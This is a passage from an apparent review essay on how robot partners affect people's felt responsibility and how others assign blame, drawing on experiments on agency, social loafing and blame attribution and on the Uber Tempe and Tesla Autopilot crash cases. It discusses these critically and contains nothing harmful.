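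If this carries over to the care home, painting a name on the robot would do little to make it a partner. A manager who gave the nurse and the robot a joint score for each evacuation might do so without meaning to. Nass and colleagues suggest that a label may work only if it makes people feel that they depend on one another. However, the study had only 14 students in each condition and did not ask them who was responsible for the final ranking. The students followed a teammate's advice more closely, but they may have felt just as answerable for the result.

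A robot can give other cues that lead people to treat it as a social actor. The communication researcher Jonathan Steuer listed five: natural language, interactivity, a human social role, human-sounding speech and human-like physical characteristics. Robots also move with apparent purpose around the rooms they share with people, which desktop computers cannot do.

### A robot in a baseball cap

In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004) tested two of these cues, appearance and role, on 292 students. Each student collected parts for remote-control devices with a partner called Chip, who knew which drawer held each part and carried the bins but could not pick anything up. Chip was a man, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot. The written instructions described Chip as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor, which made nine conditions with 32 or 33 students in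 each.

The two robots were the same machine in different coverings. One had a face, hair, a denim shirt, khaki trousers and a baseball cap, and the other was angular and metal, with a silver box for a body. A man in the next room secretly drove the robot and spoke for it. He also played the human Chip, so the voice and script stayed the same throughout. About a fifth of the students who worked with a robot suspected that it was not autonomous, but excluding them did not change the pattern of results.

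The task included deliberate snags. In one session, for example, a student needed 12 bright green connectors, found only 11 in the drawer, and had to decide whether to ask Chip what to do. After about 20 minutes the experimenter gave every pair the same scores, ranging from 72 to 100 per cent for the four bins, so that everyone had both successes and failures to account for. The students then rated how far they felt ownership of the task, how far good performance had depended on them, and three similar matters. These are their average ratings, from 1 to 7:

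| Partner | Subordinate | Peer | Supervisor | All roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 4.65 | 4.85 | 4.95 | 4.81 |
| Human-like robot | 4.62 | 4.68 | 4.60 | 4.64 |
| Machine-like robot | 5.24 | 4.92 | 4.88 | 5.02 |

Students felt less responsible with the human-like robot than with the machine-like one. The difference was a little over a third of a standard deviation, and chance would rarely produce one so large (*p* = 0.01). They felt most responsible with a machine-like subordinate, the condition closest to presenting the robot as a tool. Appearance also mattered most for subordinates, where it made a difference of 0.62 points, compared with 0.24 for peers and 0.28 for supervisors. The role labels had no clear effect by themselves.

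The results for the human partner are harder to explain. Students felt almost exactly as responsible with him as with the two robots taken together (4.81 and 4.83), although a real man should have had the largest effect if people give up responsibility as their partner becomes more human. Hinds and colleagues had expected students to identify more with the human-like robot, and tested this by counting how often they said "we" and "us". Students used such words slightly more with the machine-like robot, though the difference could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows that appearance mattered but not why. It may also understate the effect, because the human-like robot did not look very human. In a pilot study, people in a public square rated its human likeness at 3.69 out of 7, compared with 2.90 for the machine-like robot.

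Students gave the human-like robot more credit than the machine-like one (4.50 against 4.13) but did not blame it more (3.39 against 3.30). They gave a robot supervisor more blame and less credit than a robot peer or subordinate. Hinds and colleagues compare this to the boss in the *Dilbert* cartoons. Felt responsibility was almost unrelated to how much students relied on Chip, but nearly all of them relied on Chip heavily, so there was little variation in which to detect a correlation. The result is therefore weak evidence that the nurse could consult the robot constantly and still feel responsible for the evacuation.

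The questions were about ownership of a task, which is closer to role responsibility than to being answerable for a harm. Hinds and colleagues expect higher risk to strengthen their results. Higher risk could also weaken them, since someone whose mistake might kill a resident may feel responsible whatever the robot looks like.

### Feeling in control

Other experiments measure the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, or ask them to judge the time between an action, such as pressing a key, and its effect, such as a tone. People tend to perceive this interval as shorter when they caused the effect themselves, which psychologists call temporal or intentional binding.

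Neither measure is ideal. Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2020), in *Social Agency as a continuum*, warn that people overestimate their own agency in ratings, and that studies disagree on whether ratings and binding are correlated. Binding is especially hard to interpret when the partner is a machine. *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* reports binding for the actions of a humanoid robot, iCub, as well as for people's own actions. But *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) found that binding reflected the sense of agency in pairs of people but not in human-computer pairs. Ratings therefore seem the better guide here, although they measure felt control rather than responsibility. Someone who feels less in control may also feel less to blame, but the ratings don't show this.

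Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018), in *Losing Control in Social Situations*, designed a game to resemble a bystander's choice, in which a person loses something by acting but may lose more by not acting. A balloon inflated towards a pin. A player who stopped it lost between 1 and 30 points, generally fewer the larger it had grown, and a player who let it burst lost between 80 and 99. In half the rounds, the player was alone. In the rest, the player believed that another person could also stop the balloon, and that the player would lose nothing if that person did. A computer program actually controlled the other person's moves. After each round, players rated their control over the number of points lost, from 1 to 8.

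Beyer and colleagues analysed only the rounds in which the participant had stopped the balloon, and a red frame on the screen showed who had stopped it. Even so, the 20 people tested in a brain scanner rated their control about half a point lower when the other player was present. The estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.95 points), and the average drop was only 0.26 points among 19 more people who played outside the scanner.

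The proposed explanation is that wondering what the other player will do makes it harder to choose when to press, and that a harder choice feels less like one's own. The scans only partly support this. The precuneus, a brain region involved in thinking about other people's minds, was more active in shared rounds and in rounds with lower control ratings. But a statistical test did not show that this activity accounted for the other player's effect on the ratings.

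Ciardo and colleagues used the same kind of game to compare a robot with a person and with an air pump. The small robot, Cozmo, stopped the balloon by tapping a cube. The pump was supposedly faulty and sometimes broke down before the balloon burst, which saved the player's points just as the robot's tap did.

| What else could stop the balloon | People analysed | Control rating in these rounds | Control rating when only the player could stop it |
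|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 | 6.23 | 6.50 |
| Faulty air pump | 30 | 5.72 | 5.82 |
| Robot one day, person another | 26 | 6.28 | 6.58 |

Players lost slightly fewer points in the rounds with the robot in the first experiment, so poor results cannot explain their lower ratings in those rounds. The chance that the balloon would have stopped anyway is also an unlikely explanation, because it was the same with the pump, where ratings hardly fell. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people feel less in control when they see the other party as an agent with intentions.

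That conclusion depends on comparing separate groups of people. The drop of 0.27 in one group was statistically significant and the drop of 0.10 in the other was not, but this is weaker evidence than showing that the two drops differ. People in the pump experiment also gave lower ratings throughout, perhaps because a faulty pump made the set-up seem unreliable. In the third experiment, players' ratings of Cozmo's intelligence and human likeness did not predict how much control they felt, though with 26 people only a strong relationship would have shown up. All these drops are small, and players beside the robot still rated their control above 6 out of 8.

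The balloon game is also an odd kind of partnership, because each player does best when the other takes the loss. Silver and colleagues argue that people feel less agency when they act near someone they are not cooperating with, whereas real cooperation can increase it. When two people move a sofa, each may feel that "we" are moving it. If the nurse holds a fire door open while the robot carries a resident through, her situation is more like moving the sofa than stopping the balloon, and a strong sense of partnership might make her feel more in control of the evacuation. She could then feel in control of the robot's lifting even though she has no practical way to stop it.

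### Effort and missed mistakes

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) write that it is strongest among people when individual contributions are hard to assess, when the task seems unimportant, when a co-worker performs well, and when team members duplicate one another's work. A nurse who checks a reliable robot's recommendations has a capable co-worker and partly duplicates its work. In an earlier experiment, people checked the quality of chemical products after a human partner who made almost no mistakes. They checked less and less often, and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

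In *Social Loafing with Robots*, Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) looked for the same effect with a robot. Participants filled gift bags with set numbers and colours of cotton balls, working either separately from a human or robot partner or with that partner towards a shared output. Neither the number of bags nor the number of mistakes differed between the conditions, but participants reported the least effort when they worked jointly with the robot. They may have slacked in a way the count of bags could not detect, or they may only have felt they were trying less hard.

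Cymek and colleagues used a more sensitive task, in which 42 students looked for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that the students moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student uncovered and for how long. One group worked alone while an industrial robot arm called Panda appeared to inspect other boards. The other group worked "in a team" with Panda and received boards on which it had supposedly marked the defects. The marks were correct on the first 240 boards, but on the last 80, five of the 24 defects were unmarked.

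The students in the team found an average of 3.30 of those five defects, while the students working alone found 4.23. The groups did not differ significantly in search time, area uncovered, self-rated effort or felt responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the team members moved the mouse as carefully as the others but paid less attention to what it uncovered.

The statistical evidence for this is weak. The paper reports *Z* = −1.83 and *p* = 0.029, but a *Z* of that size gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test would give about 0.03 and is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but the result still depends on five defects and two small groups. The tests on search time and area also left out the last 80 boards, the only ones on which Panda missed anything. Both groups mostly answered yes to the single question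 about feeling responsible for the task, so that question could easily miss a small difference.

Even if the difference in detection is real, automation bias or practice could explain it instead of social loafing. A student who has seen 240 correctly marked boards has good reason to think that an unmarked board is sound. The students working alone may also have had more practice, since by the last block they had presumably found more than 50 defects themselves, whereas Panda had already marked every defect the others had seen. Separating these explanations would take another group of students who received the same marks from ordinary software, with no robot arm and no mention of a team.

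The loss was also small compared with what the robot contributed. Panda marked 91 of the 96 defects. If the students left its correct marks in place and found 3.30 of the other five, each pair caught about 98 per cent of all the defects, whereas people working alone caught about 80 per cent. A factory would still do much better with the robot and a slightly inattentive inspector than with a person working alone. A care home would have more reason to worry about inattention, because its robot may make mistakes in the cases where they matter most, such as when a resident has refused to be moved.

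Working near a robot can also make people try harder. *Effects of gentle and rude vitality forms in social robots on humans* (2025) cites experiments in which the mere presence of a social robot increased effort or improved performance on attention tests. In another experiment it cites, people exercised harder with an impolite robot. Psychologists call performing better around others social facilitation, and it occurs mainly in simple, familiar tasks. *Can humanoid robots be used as a cognitive offloading tool?* (2025) suggests that it is more likely with robots that seem relatable. A human-like robot might therefore make the nurse work harder on her routine rounds but feel slightly less responsible for them.

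### Partner framing or plain help

Some of these effects could arise simply because a machine does part of the work, whether or not it is called a partner. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews studies of automation in which the machine was an autopilot or a computer program rather than a teammate. In one study, people in a flight simulator had a weaker sense of having caused a manoeuvre to avoid a conflict when the autopilot did more of the work. But help does not always reduce the sense of agency. In a game where players steered a dot with delayed controls, they felt *more* in control when a program ignored only their wrong commands. The program reduced their influence over the dot but made it go where they wanted.

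How much the machine does may well matter more than how people present it. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), 300 people read about a legal decision in which an artificial intelligence played a small, moderate or large part. Their average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 out of 7 to 4.44 and then 3.87. This drop of 1.69 points is larger than the 0.38-point difference between the two robots in the parts depot, but the comparison is rough because the questions differed and these people were judging a written scenario. The lower ratings may also have been accurate, since the scenarios gave the human less authority as the machine's part grew.

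To isolate the effect of framing, an experimenter has to keep the machine's contribution the same and change only how people see it. Hinds and colleagues came close to this by dressing one robot in two ways, and their results are the best evidence that design can lower felt responsibility. Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024), in *When performing actions with robots*, varied whether people saw the robot as having intentions, and found that this affected their sense of joint agency, the feeling of having done something together. A 2026 conference poster by Gao and colleagues, listed among the Italian Institute of Technology's publications, complicates that result by reporting that people felt *less* joint agency when a robot expressed intentions. Joint agency also differs from responsibility. A nurse who feels that "we" moved a patient may feel either half or fully responsible for the move.

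People may not treat a robot on their team as a partner. Savela, Kaakinen and colleagues found in *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020) that people identified less with a work team when it included robots. *When robots reshape teams* (2026) compared all-human search-and-rescue teams with teams that included a robot. The robot did not significantly change mental workload, trust within the team or the number of victims found, but it did change measures of brain activity, including how synchronised that activity was between team members.

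Some research even suggests a robot partner could make people feel more responsible. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023) used a game in which it was unclear whether the player or the robot had caused the result. Players who saw the robot as better at mental tasks such as planning and remembering held it less responsible, possibly because they blamed themselves instead. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that people will take more responsibility for a bad loan decision if their teammate was an AI rather than a human colleague. This would make sense if people think a machine cannot take its share of the blame. It would also fit the parts depot results, where students felt slightly more responsible beside the silver robot than beside a man.

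The evidence that partner framing itself weakens responsibility is therefore thin. A human-like covering on the robot slightly lowered people's felt ownership of a task, and role labels and team names alone did little. None of these experiments shows that merely calling a robot a teammate makes people miss more of its mistakes. Shared evaluation seems to deserve more attention than the name, because it made students follow a computer's advice more closely, and because people loaf more when nobody can assess their individual work. A care home that wanted its nurses to stay alert could record each nurse's decisions separately from the robot's.

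Short laboratory experiments may also underestimate social loafing. Cymek and colleagues point out that people in a laboratory assume someone is observing them, and they recommend studies in real workplaces. The students in their experiment inspected boards for about 90 minutes, whereas a nurse might work alone with a robot for hundreds of nights before the robot makes a serious mistake.

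## Whom people blame when a human and a robot fail together

When that mistake comes, other people will judge how much to blame the nurse, and she will judge herself. How responsible she felt beforehand may not affect other people's judgement. Psychologists study these judgements by describing a failure involving a person and a machine, then asking people to rate each party's blame or divide the responsibility between them. The answers cannot establish who deserves blame, but they matter to the nurse, who could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a lift she had four seconds to stop. They also matter to the family, because somebody who deserves blame may escape it if people blame the robot instead.

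### More autonomy, more blame

Observations of a hospital delivery robot prompted one of the early experiments, Kim and Hinds's *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), which varied a robot's autonomy and transparency in a two-by-two design. Participants put more of the blame on the robot when it was more autonomous.

Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan found a similar shift with written scenarios. They surveyed 164 people about 18 workplace failures in medical, military and warehouse settings, according to Wells, in *Humans don't love work robots, and that could create a productivity paradox*. Participants divided the blame among the human, the robot and the environment. A robot described as non-autonomous received almost as little blame as the environment, while an autonomous one received almost as much as the human. According to NC State's press release, *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame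 Robots?*, people "usually" blame an autonomous robot when a human is only monitoring it. The abstract printed beneath it is more cautious and reports that humans still received the most blame overall.

In one scenario that Wells quotes, a warehouse robot "acting without human assistance" brings the wrong parts to the inspection station, and the shipment leaves late. An employee realises that the robot was wrongly stocked earlier in the day. Wells considers the robot clearly to blame, but whoever loaded it seems more to blame, since the robot delivered what it was carrying. If participants blamed the robot for errors like this, the description of it as autonomous may have influenced them more than anything it did.

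People may also blame a machine because they attribute a guilty state of mind to it, such as knowingly taking a risk. Kneer and Stuart (2021) explored this idea in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* by giving 347 people a story about an artificial intelligence that risks poisoning people with a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system was, the more blame participants shifted to it from its user.

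Most of this research uses imagined failures, but people also blame robots they have met. The University of Washington's *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie miscounted the items participants found in a scavenger hunt and denied them a $20 prize. Most participants argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In interviews, 65 per cent said Robovie was at least partly to blame. This does not show that participants blamed any person less because they blamed the robot.

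### A robot pilot and its general

Sparrow expected people to resist the idea that a robot could be morally responsible for a death. Kneer and Christen (2024) tested this in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, using his case of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. They analysed answers from 103 people in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. In their version, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and its pilot bombs the soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an autonomous system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, each from 1 to 7.

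Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the robot less morally responsible than the human pilot, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. But the robot's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not significantly different from it in Japan. Anyone who found the idea of a morally responsible robot absurd would presumably have answered 1. Kneer and Christen asked about causal responsibility just before each question about moral responsibility, so participants probably did not confuse the two.

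Participants rated the general as more morally responsible when he sent the robot than when he sent Woods, by between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations in the three countries. This contradicts Kneer and Christen's claim that people "partly exculpate" humans higher up the chain of command when they work with an autonomous system. Participants did, however, blame a general who sent a robot less than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. Replacing Woods left participants with only one person to blame. They assigned some of Woods's share to the general and the rest to the robot. The average rating for the pair hardly changed, so people wanted to blame somebody about as much as before.

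### An AI teammate and a bad loan

The general's extra responsibility resembles an effect that Greg Nyilasy and colleagues report in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*. They ran four online studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. The first member was human, and the second was either another human or an AI system. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, but participants weren't told which member had made it. They then rated, on sliders from 0 to 100, how much of the responsibility belonged to the first member, who in some versions was the participant. The average ratings were as follows.

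| Study and mistake | Participants | Whose responsibility | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination against applicants | 302 | The participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2. Falsified client finances | 602 across both versions | An employee's | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2. Wrong file numbers | as above | An employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3. Loans that clients could not repay | 296 | The participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
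| 4. Discrimination against applicants | 601 across both versions | An employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4. Discrimination against applicants | as above | The participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The human was given between 7 and 13 points more responsibility when paired with an AI than when paired with another human. (A summary table in the paper gives a difference of 14 points for the falsified finances, but only the lower figure fits the average effect of 12.15 points reported for that study.) The effect appeared even when people judged themselves. They took more than half of the responsibility in two of the three comparisons when paired with an AI, but always less than half when paired with a human colleague, as one would expect of people protecting their self-image.

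In the last three studies, between 35 and 44 of the 100 points still went to the AI's side of the scale. People also disagreed far more about how to divide the blame when an AI was involved than when it wasn't. In the case of the falsified finances, the standard deviation was 22.7 points with an AI, compared with 10.8 with two human employees, where most answers were fairly close to an even split. A nurse might therefore meet one relative who blames her for nearly everything and another who blames the robot.

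Nyilasy and colleagues think that people assign responsibility to whoever seems free to choose, and that an AI seems confined by its instructions and its role. In the second study, participants also divided 100 points of autonomy between the two team members. They gave the employee about 70 points when he worked with an AI and about 53 when he worked with a colleague. The researchers estimate that this difference in perceived autonomy accounts for 5.33 of the 12.15 points of extra responsibility, or 44 per cent. That share is uncertain because participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, and on the same kind of slider, so someone who had just blamed the employee may have given him more autonomy to match. A firmer test would change the AI's autonomy in the story and measure whether the blame changed too.

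Nyilasy and colleagues looked for other explanations. In the third study, having an AI teammate did not make people feel that their worth was more threatened. In the fourth, people thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, for example that it was less able to tell right from wrong, but these ratings did not predict how they assigned responsibility. But the researchers never measured autonomy and mind in the same study, so they could not compare the two directly.

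They also say their participants accepted blame for no good reason, because the story supported only an even split. But a participant who thought an AI cannot deserve blame had a good reason to give it none.

All four studies involved imagined bank loans and software, not robots. The researchers did not preregister the studies by publishing their predictions and planned analyses beforehand. This matters most for the first study, where the effect was small (*p* = 0.036). No one had to apologise, pay or face a disciplinary hearing after moving the slider. A nurse who might lose her job could be less willing to take responsibility for what the robot did.

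### Blaming a tool

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) tested whether people still hold a machine responsible when they regard it as a tool. In the first of two preregistered studies, 746 people read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility as another car with right of way approached. The driver's car had an AI assistant that could warn him by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. Versions of the story differed in whether the assistant was on and whether the cars crashed. Participants rated the responsibility of the driver and the assistant from −100 to 100.

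After a crash, participants rated the assistant 47 points more responsible when it was on than when it was off, and the driver 28 points less responsible. When the driver avoided a crash, the assistant's rating was 137 points higher with it on, and the driver's was 43 points lower. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. Participants described the assistant as a tool throughout.

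The 47-point rise in blame started from a very low level. After a crash, an assistant that was off scored 143 points below the driver. Since the driver could not score more than 100, that assistant scored at most −43, and the one that was on scored at most 4. On average, people were therefore at most about neutral on the claim that the AI was responsible for the crash. They were much more willing to credit it when a crash was avoided.

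In the second study, 194 people read the crash story with an ordinary warning system in place of the AI. Switching this system on lowered its responsibility rating by 14 points rather than raising it, so the machine's share does seem to depend on whether people think it is an AI. The evidence that an AI reduces the driver's responsibility is weaker. His rating fell by 17 points with the ordinary system, compared with 28 with the AI. Longin and colleagues treat the 17-point fall as no effect because it was not significant in their main statistical model, but their confidence interval for it, about 6 to 29 points, excludes zero, so any working warning system may reduce a driver's responsibility a little.

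### Blame and the robot's apparent gender

A robot's voice or manner may also affect whom people blame. In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) argue that robots often take on traits and roles that people associate with particular social groups, such as a female voice and domestic or caring work. When such a robot fails, people may expect members of the group it resembles to put things right, and blame them if they don't. The paper is a philosophical argument and reports no new experiment.

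Some of the studies it cites show that people treat machines differently by apparent gender. In one, men preferred apologetic voice assistants with female voices to those with male voices. In another, men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands, but not female robots that did the same. These findings concern liking, so they are weak evidence that people would blame a female nurse for a female-sounding robot's mistake. Stedtler and Leventi point to signs that the way people treat robots carries over to the way they treat one another, but whether blame carries over is still a guess. Researchers could test this by varying the voice of a robot that drops a resident and the sex of the nurse beside it.

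### A colleague, a robot or a hoist

Much of the conflict between these studies comes from what they compare the robot with. Suppose the woman above the kitchen dies on the stairs while the nurse is moving her with the help of a human colleague, an autonomous robot or an ordinary hoist. Furlough and his co-authors' results suggest that people would put hardly any blame on the hoist and a good deal on the robot. The loan studies suggest that they would blame the robot less than the colleague. If both are right, people would blame the nurse less if the robot replaced a hoist, but more if it replaced a colleague.

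The three-country survey fits this ordering, because people held the general more responsible when a robot replaced the human pilot. The ordering also fits McManus, Mesick and Rutchick's finding, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, that people blamed drivers more than users of autonomous vehicles. But it combines results from studies that used different stories and scales. A proper test would describe the same failure each time and change only the helper, including a version in which the nurse has no help.

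Perceived autonomy would explain the ordering, because a hoist has none and a colleague has more than a robot, but it fits a later set of results less well. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments, with 780 people in all, in which a hospital's AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. A nurse had to authorise the system's decisions, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once it was running. These are close to the advice, veto and solo arrangements in the care home. Participants held the AI responsible to practically the same degree in all three, although a system that nobody can stop seems the most autonomous. They judged the nurse's responsibility to be much the same whether she had to authorise decisions or could only intervene, but very different when she had no control. Replacing the advice arrangement with a veto is therefore unlikely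 to make outsiders judge the nurse more leniently.

The hospital story also let participants blame the IT staff who had designed the system and the board that had commissioned it. In the second experiment, some participants read about a system that failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. They held the IT staff and the board more responsible than other participants did, but they held the nurse no less responsible. Studies that offer only a human and a machine to blame can miss this, and may overstate how readily people blame the machine.

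In the loan studies, nobody knew who had made the mistake, so participants had to rely on their assumptions about people and machines. These assumptions seem to count for less when people know who made the mistake. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, using cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. Blaming one party more also reduced the blame for the other.

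*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) found both patterns in cars with two drivers, one of whom could override the other. When only one driver made an error, people blamed a machine as much as a human. When one driver erred and the other failed to step in, people blamed a machine less if it shared the car with a human than if machines did all the driving. But uncertainty cannot explain everything, because people held the robot pilot less responsible than the human one for bombing the surrendering soldiers, even though there was no doubt about who had done it.

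Some results fit none of these explanations. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), people blamed robots that gave moral advice more than humans who gave the same advice. When the adviser had recommended doing nothing, the average blame was 5.3 for a robot and 3.4 for a human. When the adviser had recommended acting, it was 4.2 and 3.3, a difference that could be due to chance. This conflicts with the idea that robots take less blame than people in the same role. Perhaps participants thought that a robot should not give moral advice and blamed it for that as well, but this is speculation. Stedtler and Leventi also cite an experiment in which people gave *more* responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency, the reverse of what Furlough and his co-authors found.

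How people judge the person in charge is just as unsettled. Kneer and Christen cite a 2022 study by Feier and colleagues in which superiors escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than to a person. General Smith fared worse with the machine, but deciding whether to punish someone may differ from rating how responsible he is. A care-home manager could face both kinds of judgement. Most participants in these studies read a short story and gave their ratings on a slider; jurors, who hear evidence from both sides before they divide the fault, may judge differently.

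## Liability for robot harm in courts and statutes

*Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Elish (2019), describes the danger that the night nurse faces, which is that an operator who barely controlled a technology takes the blame for the harm and so protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, although that part protects the people inside.

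One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. By contrast, the press blamed the computer when the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses, because the machine's screen indicated that it had delivered nothing.

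Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, though she expects those perceptions to influence the law. Prosecutors and jurors had to decide who was legally responsible for two American car crashes.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

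| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object, partly in its lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
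| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in its path, and withholds braking for one second | Looks up about now |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. The car was more than 100 metres away when its radar first detected her, and it could have stopped in less than half that distance even within Uber's braking limits. By the time the software predicted a collision, the car could no longer avoid one within those limits, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.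 Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking.

Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the car's radar might have interfered with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

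While the car was moving, Vasquez spent about a third of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Phone records show that she was streaming a television programme. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but it registered no touch from her in the last 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said that she was looking at a work messaging app on one phone while the programme played on another, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

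The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its drivers, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown drivers looking away. The investigators described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the inattention that sets in when people rarely have to intervene.

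Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney's office found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that a crash had been bound to happen with only one employee in the car, and the prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

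The case fits Elish's idea only in part, because Vasquez could have prevented the death by watching the road and so deserved some of the blame. But Uber could also have prevented it by keeping the car off public roads until its software could cope with someone crossing there, and it had designed a job at which human attention predictably fails. Responsibility was shared between them, which makes this a case of structural diffusion, but only Vasquez was criminally charged and convicted.

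### The verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

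Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla, and a case against the manufacturer had to rest on the car's design or its warnings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three alleged design defects: drivers could switch Autopilot on in places like the crash site, the car did not use a camera to check that they were paying attention, and it did not brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. The plaintiffs also alleged that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

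In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of that $129 million is about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

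In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) called the crash "entirely the doing of a driver" who had been reckless, and argued that no car in the world could have prevented it in 2019. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the challenge in February 2026. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her view that the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August 2026.

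As part of its appeal, Tesla says that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensation, or about $128 million. If the cap were based on the full $129 million in compensation, it would be $387 million, and the jury's punitive award would fall within it. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

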